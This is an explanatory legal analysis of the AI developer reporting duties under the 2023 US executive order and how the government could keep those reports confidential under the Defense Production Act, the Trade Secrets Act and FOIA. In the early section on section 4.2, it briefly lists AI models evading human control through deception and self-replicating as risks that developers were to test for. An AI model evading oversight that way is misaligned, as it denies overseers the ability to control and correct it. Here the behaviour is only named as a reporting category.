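# Confidentiality and government use of AI developer reports under the 2023 US executive order

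## What developers had to report, and what became of the duty

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. Most of it required federal agencies to write guidance, run studies or hire people, but Section 4.2 also affected private companies. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of the most powerful AI models report to the government on how they trained and protected those models and what their safety tests had found. The Commerce Department sent out one survey and proposed a rule that would have made the reporting regular. President Donald Trump revoked the order after a little under fifteen months, before the department had finished the rule.

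Developers had to report information that companies share with very few outsiders. A description of how a developer guards its model would help a regulator judge the defenses but would also help a thief get past them.

### The duty in section 4.2

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), the order itself, put the duty on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. It defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks;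 and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards for users.

Companies had to supply information on three subjects, and to keep supplying it "on an ongoing basis":

- Training. Any current or planned work on training, developing or producing such a model, with the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
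- Model weights. These are the numbers inside a trained model that determine what it produces from a given input, and whoever copies them has the model. Companies had to say who owned and who possessed them, and how they guarded them.
- Red-team results. In red-teaming, testers take the part of an adversary and try to make a model fail or do something dangerous. Companies had to hand over the results and describe what they had done in response.

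Under the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model could make biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop or use, discover and exploit software vulnerabilities, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself or spread. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had never checked its model for help with bioweapons would have had no results to report on that subject.

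A separate duty covered computing clusters, the large groups of linked machines on which developers train models. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a big enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

Computing clusters needed a numerical threshold, and so did "potential dual-use foundation models", since nobody can observe the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. The order left the technical conditions to the Secretary of Commerce and set defaults for the meantime. A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. A cluster was covered if its machines were in a single data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.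 A cluster exactly at this threshold, running at full theoretical speed, would take a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs would take longer because they run well below theoretical speed.

Computing power is an imperfect proxy for danger, but developers can calculate it before training starts. A harmless model could exceed the reporting threshold, and a smaller model with dangerous abilities could fall below it.

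### Why the order used the Defense Production Act

A president generally needs a statute to impose a duty on private companies, and Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to report. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President steer industry for national defense. At a July 2024 hearing, printed as the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026), Senator Sherrod Brown described the Act's better-known powers, which let the government allocate and prioritize critical materials and increase domestic production where industry falls short. Section 705 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4555) also lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and it expressly covers studies of what American industry can do to support the national defense. An earlier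 executive order had delegated that power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and industrial surveys. The choice of statute also settled much of the question of confidentiality, because section 705(d) restricts what the government may disclose of the information it obtains.

In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the notice that proposed the reporting rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that AI safety tests are relevant to defense production. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI models, and BIS expected more capable models to go into the same products. It reasoned that the state of the AI industry, including the reliability and security of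 its products, was therefore part of the state of the defense industry, which BIS had surveyed for years.

Opponents thought this stretched a wartime law too far. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, questioned Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and argued that Congress had meant the Act for securing wartime supplies. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), she cited other recent uses of the Act, such as for semiconductors, and did not defend this one directly. The foundation is an advocacy group that fought the rule, so its account is partisan. In October the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) filed a formal comment calling the proposal a misuse of the Act and a threat to proprietary business information.

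The government had the stronger textual argument for a survey, since section 705 explicitly mentions industry studies and the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security. The objection is stronger against a standing duty to report every quarter, with questions about bioweapons and self-replication, because that is further from an ordinary study of industrial capacity. BIS never issued a final rule that an opponent could have challenged in court.

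### The 2024 survey

BIS issued its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline for the Commerce Department. The survey was mandatory, but BIS sent it only to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models, so a developer that BIS had overlooked would not have received it.

Raimondo announced it the same day at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* quoted her as saying that companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and share the safety data for review. She did not indicate what the government might do with the information. The article also pointed out that the plans alone could be commercially sensitive, since OpenAI had revealed little about a successor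 to GPT-4, then its best model, and the government might now be the first to know when serious work on one began.

Her description fitted a permanent system better than a single questionnaire. By September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was calling the exercise a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the press release that accompanied the proposed rule.

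Very little is public about the replies. The fullest official statement is one sentence in the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (October 2024), which reports that developers of the most powerful systems had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they possessed. The department did not name the developers, say how many had reported, or summarize their replies. Withholding such details was normal for BIS. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary whose office handled the work, had told the Senate Banking Committee in July that the Defense Production Act let her bureau send industry "highly confidential and bespoke surveys".

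At least one person tried to obtain the companies' replies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from a federal agency and requires the agency to release them unless an exemption applies. In July 2024, Holmes (*AI disclosures*, 2024) requested everything companies had sent to the Commerce Department under section 4.2, naming Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The list shows which companies a well-informed outsider expected to have replied, but it is not evidence that any of them did. The request went to NIST, although BIS had run the survey. NIST replied, but no company's report is known to have become public as a result.

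### The proposed rule

A survey covers only one moment, but the order had asked for information on an ongoing basis. On 9 September 2024, BIS announced a proposed rule for ongoing reporting. The Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, published it on 11 September, with comments due by 11 October.

Under the proposal, a person or organization would have to notify BIS if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring or developing a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or if it planned to do either within six months. The notification would be a short email, due in the middle of January, April, July and October. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have a fixed time to answer them. Almost all the sensitive information would therefore have come in reply to questions that BIS had not yet written.

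The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the order's headline numbers and changed several things around them:

- The network speed that defined a cluster rose from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and the condition that all the machines sit in one data center disappeared.
- Models trained mainly on biological data, with their lower threshold of 10^23 operations, were to have a separate survey.
- Any training run above the threshold triggered the notification, whether or not the model met the rest of the definition of a dual-use foundation model. "Training" included later fine-tuning as well as the initial run.
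- The questions could cover a fourth subject, "other information" on safety, reliability or risks to national security. BIS listed this among the things the order required, but the order's own list has only the three.

The last change mattered most for confidentiality, because it left companies unable to tell from the rule alone what they would eventually have to report.

A company that no longer had anything to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. Companies that had fully answered the 2024 survey would have had to report only additions and changes.

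BIS expected the rule to apply to very few companies. It estimated that zero to 15 were above the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and said the minimum computing threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The range starts at zero even though companies had already answered a survey, probably because the survey also went to firms that were only planning such models, while the estimate counted only companies already above the thresholds. BIS estimated that reporting would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

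With so few companies in the group, it would have been hard to keep the reports confidential just by leaving out names. A reader who knows the industry could often guess which of a dozen firms had reported a computing cluster of a certain size in a certain state.

### Revocation, and what came after

Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, which had cited the order as part of its legal authority, went no further. It seems to have lapsed without a formal withdrawal. An online tracker of Federal Register documents lists it only as a proposed rule, with no matching final rule, and no withdrawal notice is known.

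The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, but it did not repeal the Defense Production Act or erase the answers the government had already collected. There is no known official account of whether BIS kept those answers, passed them to another agency or destroyed them.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-team results. The new order does not revive section 4.2, because it is voluntary and concentrates on cybersecurity, but officials who receive such answers will have to handle much the same material. Secrecy has already become an issue under the new order too. In August 2026 the watchdog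 group Protect Democracy asked BIS for the full text of the voluntary framework, which an administration official had described as complete by the start of that month (*Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026).

### What an official holding a report had to settle

A developer's survey answer to BIS in the spring of 2024 might have described a training run planned for the autumn, the locks and access controls protecting the model's weights, and a test in which the previous model gave some help with a dangerous biological procedure.

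The employee would need to know what section 705(d) barred the government from publishing or disclosing, and who could lift that restriction. If a journalist requested the document under FOIA, someone would have to decide whether an exemption covered all of it or only parts. NIST's model testers, an intelligence agency or a committee of Congress might also ask for the report, and some of them might have a right to see it that the public lacked. Each new holder would have to keep its copies from careless colleagues and foreign intelligence services. Other questions were whether anyone at BIS could tell if the test result was alarming or if the company had left something out, and whether the government had any power to act on an alarming result before the autumn.

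## What the Defense Production Act kept confidential

Developers that answered BIS in 2024 relied mainly on section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act to keep their answers secret. It forbids anyone to publish or disclose certain information that the government has obtained under section 705, and makes a willful breach a crime. BIS's survey regulations extend that ban to every survey answer, whether or not the company requests confidentiality. The answers therefore had strong protection, but protection was less certain for quarterly notifications, industry totals and answers still on file when the Act lapsed in October 2025.

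### The wording of section 705(d)

Section 705 of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950), as amended to December 2023, a month before the survey went out, protects "information obtained under this section". The section lets the government demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, so the protection covers more than questionnaires. It does not cover information that a company volunteers. When the Bureau of Industry and Security invited comments on its proposed rule, it told companies to mark confidential pages, justify keeping them secret and supply a public version. It would publish any electronic file whose name did not begin with "BC". If a company had described the same computing cluster in a comment and in a survey answer, only the survey answer would have been protected automatically.

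The ban on disclosure covers information if the President deems it confidential or if "the person furnishing such information" requests confidential treatment. The Act sets no standard for what counts as confidential, so a company does not have to show that the information has commercial value or that releasing it would cause harm. The text also gives the government no power to refuse a company's request.

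Only the company that furnishes information can request confidential treatment for it, even when the secret belongs to someone else. For example, a cloud provider reporting a cluster might have had to describe a customer's training run. The customer had the most to lose but could not make the request, so it would have depended on the government to deem the information confidential.

The Act bars disclosing confidential information as well as publishing it, and telling even one person can count as disclosure. It makes no exception for recipients who promise secrecy and does not list approved recipients, so whether federal agencies may share the information with each other is open to argument.

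Section 705(d) does not restrict how officials use the information. Staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could rely on a developer's answers when they made policy or decided what to ask next. BIS promises on its survey page that individual responses will not affect an organization's eligibility for government funding, but section 705(d) contains no such guarantee. Section 710(f) of the Act makes it a crime for officials to use confidential information to speculate on a commodity exchange, but if an official had read about a planned cluster and bought shares in a chipmaker, prosecutors would have had to rely on ordinary insider-trading law.

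The government may lift the ban if the President determines that withholding the information is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The Act defines national defense as military and energy production, certain aid to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space and directly related activities. A finding that publication would be useful, or that the public has a legitimate interest in the information, is not enough.

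Some AI safety findings would have met that test more easily than others. A result showing that a model helps amateurs make a pathogen could plausibly fall under homeland security. But the proposed rule's definition of red-teaming also included looking for discriminatory outputs, and it is hard to see how keeping such a finding secret would harm national defense. BIS could have required companies to report results that it had almost no lawful way to publish.

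The exception also applies in the same way to publication and to disclosure to a single person. If a report had revealed a weakness in security software that several developers used, BIS could have given the other developers a general warning. But to share the details of the first company's answer with them, it would have needed the same determination as for full publication. The Act does not require the government to notify the company, hold a hearing or give written reasons before making that determination.

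The penalty for a willful violation is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine is probably higher in practice, because a general sentencing statute, 18 U.S.C. 3571, lets courts fine an individual up to $100,000 for a misdemeanor of this grade, and the Act does not exempt the offense from that statute. The penalty applies to "any person", so prosecutors could charge a contractor as well as an official. An official who sent a report to the wrong address by mistake would not have acted willfully, so would not have committed a crime under this provision. Section 705(d) does not provide compensation for a company whose secret is disclosed.

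### The automatic rule in BIS's regulations

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies section 705(d) through its industrial survey regulations, part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under section 702.3, BIS "deems all information submitted in response to a survey" to be confidential, so a company's answers were protected even if it did not mark them confidential. The rule has no exception for trivial or public material, so the name of a company's contact person had the same protection as a description of how it secured its model weights. Companies may still request confidential treatment. This is a sensible precaution because a request brings the information under the Act's disclosure ban without relying on BIS's blanket rule.

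Section 702.3 also identifies the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS, as the official who can lift the protection under authority delegated by the President. The notice of the proposed rule described the decision as the President's, so a reader could easily have missed the delegation. The President could presumably still make the decision himself, since delegating a power does not ordinarily mean giving it up.

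The arrangement gave the decision to someone who could get expert advice on a report quickly, but it also let the head of the agency that had promised secrecy end that secrecy. Part 702 sets no criteria beyond the Act's phrase and does not require the Under Secretary to consult the company or another agency. No known determination has lifted the protection of an AI developer's report.

Under section 702.4 of the regulations, a private non-disclosure agreement does not excuse anyone from answering a survey. The cloud provider in the earlier example would have had to report its customer's secrets even if it had promised not to. The customer could not have recovered its losses from the provider, because section 707 of the Act protects a company from damages for complying with a regulation, even if a court later finds the regulation invalid. The customer's main protection was the automatic rule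 in section 702.3.

### Whether a quarterly notification was a survey answer

Section 702.3 suited the 2024 questionnaire better than it suited the proposed rule. Under the rule, a company would have had 30 days to answer the questions BIS sent after each quarterly notification, and those answers would plainly have been survey responses. But the notification email would have arrived before BIS had asked that company anything, and it might have contained the first news of a new model to reach anyone outside the company.

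Section 702.6 defines a survey as a questionnaire "or other request for information that collects detailed information and data" to support an industry assessment and a study. Its definition of "confidential" only refers back to the Act's disclosure ban. A competitor or journalist seeking the emails could have argued that a line announcing a training run is not detailed data. The proposed rule also covered notifications and answers to questions in separate paragraphs, and its regulatory text had no confidentiality clause of its own.

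BIS could reasonably have replied that a regulation requiring information every quarter is a standing request for information. The bureau also planned to put the new duty in part 702 and to collect the information under its existing paperwork approval for industry surveys. When it estimated the burden on companies, it called the new collection a "specific survey".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wrote in the preamble, the explanatory part of the notice, that "all information submitted to the Department under this rule will be treated as confidential". That statement plainly includes notifications, and it shows how BIS read its own regulations. But a preamble is not part of the regulation, and this one relied on section 702.3, whose wording causes the doubt. The Act does not require the government to deem information confidential in any particular form, so the same statement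 in a final rule might have been enough by itself.

Section 705(d) would probably have covered the emails. A company could have removed any doubt by adding a sentence to its email asking for confidential treatment, because the Act allows that request for anything the government obtains under section 705. BIS could have removed the doubt for all companies by adding "or notification" to section 702.3.

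### Totals, public facts and the company's own copy

BIS conducts surveys in order to write studies, so it has to be able to say something about the results. It usually combines them, and it says on its survey page that the forecasts it collects are for "aggregate, statistical purposes". The Act does not mention aggregates, but the natural reading is that BIS may publish a total if nobody can work out any one company's answer from it.

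That condition is hard to meet in an industry with so few companies. Suppose BIS had announced that three companies together held clusters capable of 6 × 10^20 operations per second. A company that owned 2 × 10^20 would have known that its two rivals together held 4 × 10^20. If one rival had already advertised a cluster of 1 × 10^20, the other's must have been 3 × 10^20. Statistical agencies commonly suppress totals drawn from a handful of respondents, but part 702 sets no minimum number of respondents. The Commerce Department avoided the problem in October 2024 by describing only the kinds of information it had received, without giving figures.

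The ban covers only information that BIS obtained from companies. It therefore does not cover the blank questionnaire or the list of companies to which BIS decided to send it. The government would have needed a different legal ground to keep either secret. The list of companies that replied is harder to classify, because BIS learned who had replied only by receiving their answers.

The government can also learn the same fact from more than one source. If a developer's building permit showed the size of a new data center, a BIS official could have cited the permit, but adding that the developer's report gave the same figure would have disclosed part of the report. Section 705(d) has no exception for information that is already public, so the safe course was to cite the public document and decline to say whether the developer's report matched it.

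On any sensible reading, developers remained free to publish their own test results, because they had those results before BIS asked and had not obtained them under section 705. The wording is slightly awkward, since the penalty applies to "any person" and BIS deems the answers confidential regardless of what the company wants. But it would be strange to use a provision that lets a company request confidentiality to prosecute that company for disclosing its own information.

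If critics had accused a developer of hiding a dangerous result from the government, the developer could have published the answer it sent to BIS. But Part 702 has no procedure for a company to waive confidentiality, so BIS might have thought it could not confirm that the published answer was genuine unless the Under Secretary made a national defense determination.

### The Trade Secrets Act

A second criminal statute, the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905), covers some of the material that section 705(d) leaves out. It prohibits federal officers and employees from revealing, in any way "not authorized by law", certain business information they receive through their work. This includes trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, apparatus, and details of a company's income and spending. The maximum prison term is again one year, and anyone convicted must be removed from their job.

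This statute applies however the government got the information. It would have covered a security plan that a developer volunteered to NIST, and a notification email that a court refused to treat as a survey answer. In other respects it is narrower than section 705(d), which applies to anyone and whatever the subject of the information. This statute applies mainly to federal personnel and only to the kinds of information it lists. Details of how a developer trains or guards a model fit the list easily, but it might be disputed whether a bare finding that a model failed a safety test does.

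The Trade Secrets Act would not have stopped the Under Secretary from using the national defense exception. Congress wrote that exception into the Defense Production Act, so a disclosure that complied with it would have been "authorized by law".

### Contesting a decision to disclose

Neither statute expressly gives a company the right to sue over a disclosure. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler tried to stop the government from releasing employment data the carmaker had filed as a federal contractor. The Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act but can challenge an agency's decision to disclose under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act and how courts review their actions. A court may set the decision aside if the disclosure would break the law.

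An AI developer could probably have done the same. Section 709 of the Defense Production Act exempts regulations issued under it from sections 551 through 559 of title 5, which include the ordinary rulemaking procedures. The exemption does not cover the title's provisions on judicial review, which are in sections 701 through 706. Section 706(b) of the Defense Production Act also gives federal district courts jurisdiction over civil actions to stop violations of the act.

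The developer would have had a strong case if an official planned to release a report without a determination, or with one made by someone who lacked the authority. Its case would have been weak against a determination signed by the Under Secretary, because judges rarely second-guess the executive on national defense and the government could have argued that the law leaves the decision wholly to its discretion. A determination by the President would have been even harder to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act.

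Timing would have been the greater practical obstacle to a lawsuit, because section 702.3 does not require BIS to warn a company before lifting the confidentiality of its information. A company might have learned of a disclosure only after publication, when a lawsuit could not make the information secret again.

### Whether the protection outlived its sources

The protection remained after Trump revoked the 2023 order, because the order had not created it. BIS had obtained the answers under section 705, and section 702.3 applied to them as soon as companies submitted them. BIS still runs surveys of this kind. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on additive manufacturing.

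The expiry of the Defense Production Act is a more difficult problem. Most of the Act expires on a set date unless Congress extends it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 through August 1991 and from October through November 2025. Section 717(a) ends all of title VII except sections 707, 708 and 721. Section 705 is in title VII and is not one of the exceptions, so the confidentiality rule expires on the same day as the power to send surveys.

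| Law that renewed the Act | When it became law | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Public Law 119-37 | 12 November 2025, after a lapse of six weeks | 30 January 2026 |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 | December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) gives the date the lapse ended, and the Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives the January and September expiry dates. Section 2004 of the bill containing the latest extension replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the bill the day after the House passed it, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee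 Authority* (2026).

For six weeks in the autumn of 2025, any survey answers left in BIS's files were covered by a confidentiality rule that, according to the Act's text, had expired. Section 717(c) of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4564(c)) is a savings clause, a provision that preserves certain matters after a law ends. It allows the government to keep carrying out any contract, guarantee, commitment "or other obligation" it entered into before the expiry date, and to protect money it has paid out. It does not mention information. A developer could have argued that BIS's promise of confidentiality was a commitment of this kind, but the surrounding words are about contracts and money, and a company that answers a compulsory survey has not really entered into an agreement.

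A better argument rests on section 705(a), which entitles the President to collect information "while this Act is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter". Congress is very unlikely to have wanted officials to collect information for those two years with no duty to keep it confidential, so the duty presumably lasts as long as the power. But section 717(a) ends section 705 without making an exception for the two years, so a court would have had to decide which provision controlled.

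The lapse would have mattered most to someone accused of a leak. Section 706(b) preserves prosecutions for offenses committed before the Act expired, so an official who leaked a report in 2024 could still have faced charges in October 2025. An official who leaked the same report during the lapse would have had a serious defense to a charge under section 705(d). Congress could not have removed that defense when it renewed the Act in November, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Section 706(b) also preserves lawsuits over rights that arose before the Act expired, and a developer could have argued that its right to confidentiality arose when it handed over its answers.

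The lapse weakened the government's position on any FOIA request that an agency had to decide in those weeks, because one FOIA exemption depends on another statute requiring secrecy. It did not require BIS to publish anything, and the Trade Secrets Act, which has no expiry date, still applied to federal employees.

The same questions will return if Congress lets the Act expire on 11 December 2026. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend it to 30 September 2031, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) includes another round of temporary extensions among the likely outcomes for the programs that expire on 11 December. A new date would only postpone the problem for information the government already holds.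 To solve it, Congress would have to make section 705(d) permanent, as it has already done with section 707, which shields companies that comply.

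## Answering a public request for a report

Section 705(d) stopped officials from publishing a developer's report on their own initiative. Under FOIA, however, an agency must release a requested record unless one of nine exemptions covers it, and must prove that the exemption applies if the requester sues. If someone had requested a report, BIS could therefore have kept its promise of confidentiality only if an exemption covered the report. Three were relevant: Exemption 3, for information that another statute keeps secret; Exemption 4, for trade secrets and confidential business information; and Exemption 1, for classified information.

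BIS could probably have withheld most of a report. But the exemption that best matched its promise to developers, Exemption 3, was also the most open to challenge.

### Finding the report and warning the company

Suppose a journalist had asked the Commerce Department in June 2024 for everything that Larkspur, an invented AI developer, had sent in reply to the 2024 survey. Each bureau of the department answers for its own records, so the request would first have had to reach BIS, not NIST, where Holmes had sent his. FOIA allows 20 working days for an answer. The count starts when the right office receives the request or ten days after another FOIA office in the department receives it, whichever is earlier.

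A records officer at BIS would then have searched for the survey answer, any follow-up questions and related emails. FOIA covers only records that the agency has created or obtained and still controls. If Larkspur had shown its test logs to BIS staff on a company laptop and then taken the laptop back, the officer would have had no logs to release, but FOIA would have covered any notes the staff made. FOIA also does not require an agency to create new documents to answer a question.

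If the officer thought that any of Larkspur's business information might have to be released, the officer next had to tell the company. Executive Order 12600, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1987, requires an agency to notify the business and consider its objections. If the agency overrules the objections, it must explain why in writing before a stated release date. Larkspur could have used that time to sue, as Chrysler did. The order does not require notice when the agency has already decided to withhold the information.

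A FOIA request thus gave a company more warning than BIS's survey rules, which required none.

### Whether section 705(d) qualifies under Exemption 3

Exemption 3 would have been the officer's first choice, because it could cover an entire survey answer without the agency having to show that release would do harm. But FOIA limits the exemption to secrecy statutes that require withholding in a way that leaves "no discretion on the issue", set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of matters to be withheld.

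The most relevant ruling on these tests is *American Jewish Congress v. Kreps* (1978), decided by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. The American Jewish Congress asked the Commerce Department for reports in which exporters disclosed requests to join foreign boycotts of countries friendly to the United States. The department supplied statistics but withheld anything that might identify an exporter, relying on section 7(c) of the Export Administration Act of 1969. That clause was almost identical to section 705(d). It protected information "deemed confidential" or for which the company had requested confidential treatment, unless the head of the agency found that withholding it was "contrary to the national interest".

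The court held that the clause failed both tests. The clause left officials discretion because they could decide that the national interest favored release. It did not name a particular type of matter, because it covered anything the department obtained under any part of the export law, and the department could greatly expand what it collected. "National interest" was not a particular criterion either. Congress had narrowed Exemption 3 in 1976 to exclude a statute that let officials withhold records according to the "interest of the public", and the judges saw no meaningful difference between the two phrases.

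Section 705(d) fails the no-discretion test for the same reason. It lets the President or Under Secretary release information when secrecy would harm the national defense, which gives them some discretion, even if they rarely use it.

The government would have had a better chance with the test of particular criteria. The Defense Production Act defines "national defense", and the D.C. Circuit had contrasted the export clause with a provision of the Atomic Energy Act that allows publication only when it poses no undue risk to "the common defense and security". But under section 705(d), the official considers whether secrecy would harm the national defense, not whether publication would. If a company requested confidentiality for its contact person's telephone number, the number would stay secret simply because secrecy would do no harm, even though Congress had not identified any danger in publishing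 it.

The government could also have argued that section 705(d) names a type of information, because it covers only what officials obtain under one section of the Act. But that section lets them obtain almost any information relevant to national defense. In *Kreps* the judges worried about an agency collecting material that Congress had not considered when it wrote the secrecy clause. Reports on AI red-teaming, demanded under a 1950 law, are a good example of such material.

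Congress could have fixed the problem as it did after *Kreps*, when it rewrote the export clause in 1979 to protect information about license applications in particular. In *Wisconsin Project v. Commerce* (2003), the D.C. Circuit had "little difficulty" accepting the new version, even though it still let the Secretary of Commerce release information in the national interest. A statute can therefore leave officials some discretion if it is specific about what it protects, so the greater weakness of section 705(d) is its breadth.

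BIS could not have fixed that weakness by regulation. The D.C. Circuit said in a 1987 ruling, quoted in the Department of Justice's *Exemption 3*, a chapter of its FOIA guide, that the intent to keep matters secret must appear in the words of the statute or in FOIA's legislative history, and that an agency's interpretation is not enough. BIS's rule that all survey answers are confidential is an agency's decision, so it would not have been enough. The Trade Secrets Act would not have helped either, because a court has rejected it as an Exemption 3 statute, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 3*.

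A court that followed *Kreps* would therefore probably have rejected section 705(d) as a ground for withholding a report. FOIA lets any requester sue in Washington, where *Kreps* is binding. Section 705(d) would still have had some effect, however. The D.C. Circuit said that the export clause still barred officials from releasing information when FOIA did not require it, and that other exemptions might still protect the boycott reports.

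### What the official lists show

No court appears to have decided the question for section 705(d). The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (July 2026) does not list section 705(d), which is codified at 50 U.S.C. 4555(d). The only Defense Production Act provision it lists is 50 U.S.C. 4565(c)(1), which protects filings with the committee that reviews foreign investments. The only authority it cites for that entry is an unpublished 2021 decision by a district court in South Carolina.

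Its absence could mean that courts had rejected it or that they had never considered it, because the list leaves out both kinds of statute. The second explanation is more likely. A search for rulings under the provision's older citation, 50 U.S.C. App. 2155, found none, and the annual FOIA reports also support this explanation. The Department of Commerce's *DOC FOIA Annual Report* (2025) records that BIS relied on section 705(d) once in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, with "N/A" in the column for court decisions. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3* shows that the Commerce Department relied on it four times in the following year. That document marks statutes that courts have accepted with an asterisk, and section 705(d) has none. Neither document identifies the records involved, which could have come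 from any industrial survey.

The foreign-investment clause also weakens the government's case because it expressly exempts the filings from disclosure under FOIA. Congress therefore knew how to write such an exemption into the Defense Production Act and did not do so in section 705(d). Even the Department of Commerce's *Exemption 3 Statutes*, an undated list for the department's staff and requesters, includes the foreign-investment clause and omits section 705(d).

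A careful BIS officer would still have cited section 705(d), since no court had rejected it, and would also have claimed Exemption 4 for the same pages in case a court later did.

### Later statutes and lapsed ones

For Exemption 3 to apply, the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 also requires a secrecy statute enacted after 28 October 2009 to specifically cite the exemption. Section 705(d) does not cite it, but was enacted long before that date. The requirement would therefore apply only if Congress enacted the section again when it later extended the Defense Production Act.

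Courts have disagreed about a clause that Congress did re-enact. For years, spending laws have restricted the release of a federal database on firearms, and Congress repeated the restriction in 2011 without citing Exemption 3. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Department of Justice* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that the repeated restriction no longer qualified under that exemption. The Second Circuit, in New York, held the same month that it did. The Department of Justice list includes the New York ruling and a 2026 decision by a district court in Washington that also favors the government.

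An ordinary extension of the Defense Production Act gives a requester a weaker argument than the firearms laws did, because it changes the Act's expiry date but not the words of section 705(d). The extension of November 2025 is more vulnerable because the Act had lapsed for six weeks, so a requester could argue that Congress had enacted the secrecy rule anew. The government could reply that, even after the lapse, Congress was amending an existing law's expiry date. The government's reading seems better, but Congress could avoid the dispute by citing Exemption 3 when it next renews the Act.

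The lapse also makes it unclear whether any statute would support withholding a report under Exemption 3 if the request came in while section 705(d) was out of force.

*Wisconsin Project* dealt with a much longer gap, which began when the Export Administration Act expired in 1994. In 1999 the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, asked for detailed records of applications filed since 1995 to export goods with both military and civilian uses to China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. The Commerce Department released totals and withheld the details. The group argued that the exemption requires a statute and that none was in force when exporters filed the applications or when the group requested the records.

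The D.C. Circuit rejected this as too formal, with one judge dissenting. It looked instead for evidence that Congress wanted the information kept secret, and found ample evidence. Every version of the export law had a confidentiality clause. When Congress passed an emergency powers law, it expected presidents to use that law to keep the export rules running during lapses, and presidents had done so by executive order each time. Congress had also revived the export law while the case was under way, although the law expired again before the district court ruled.

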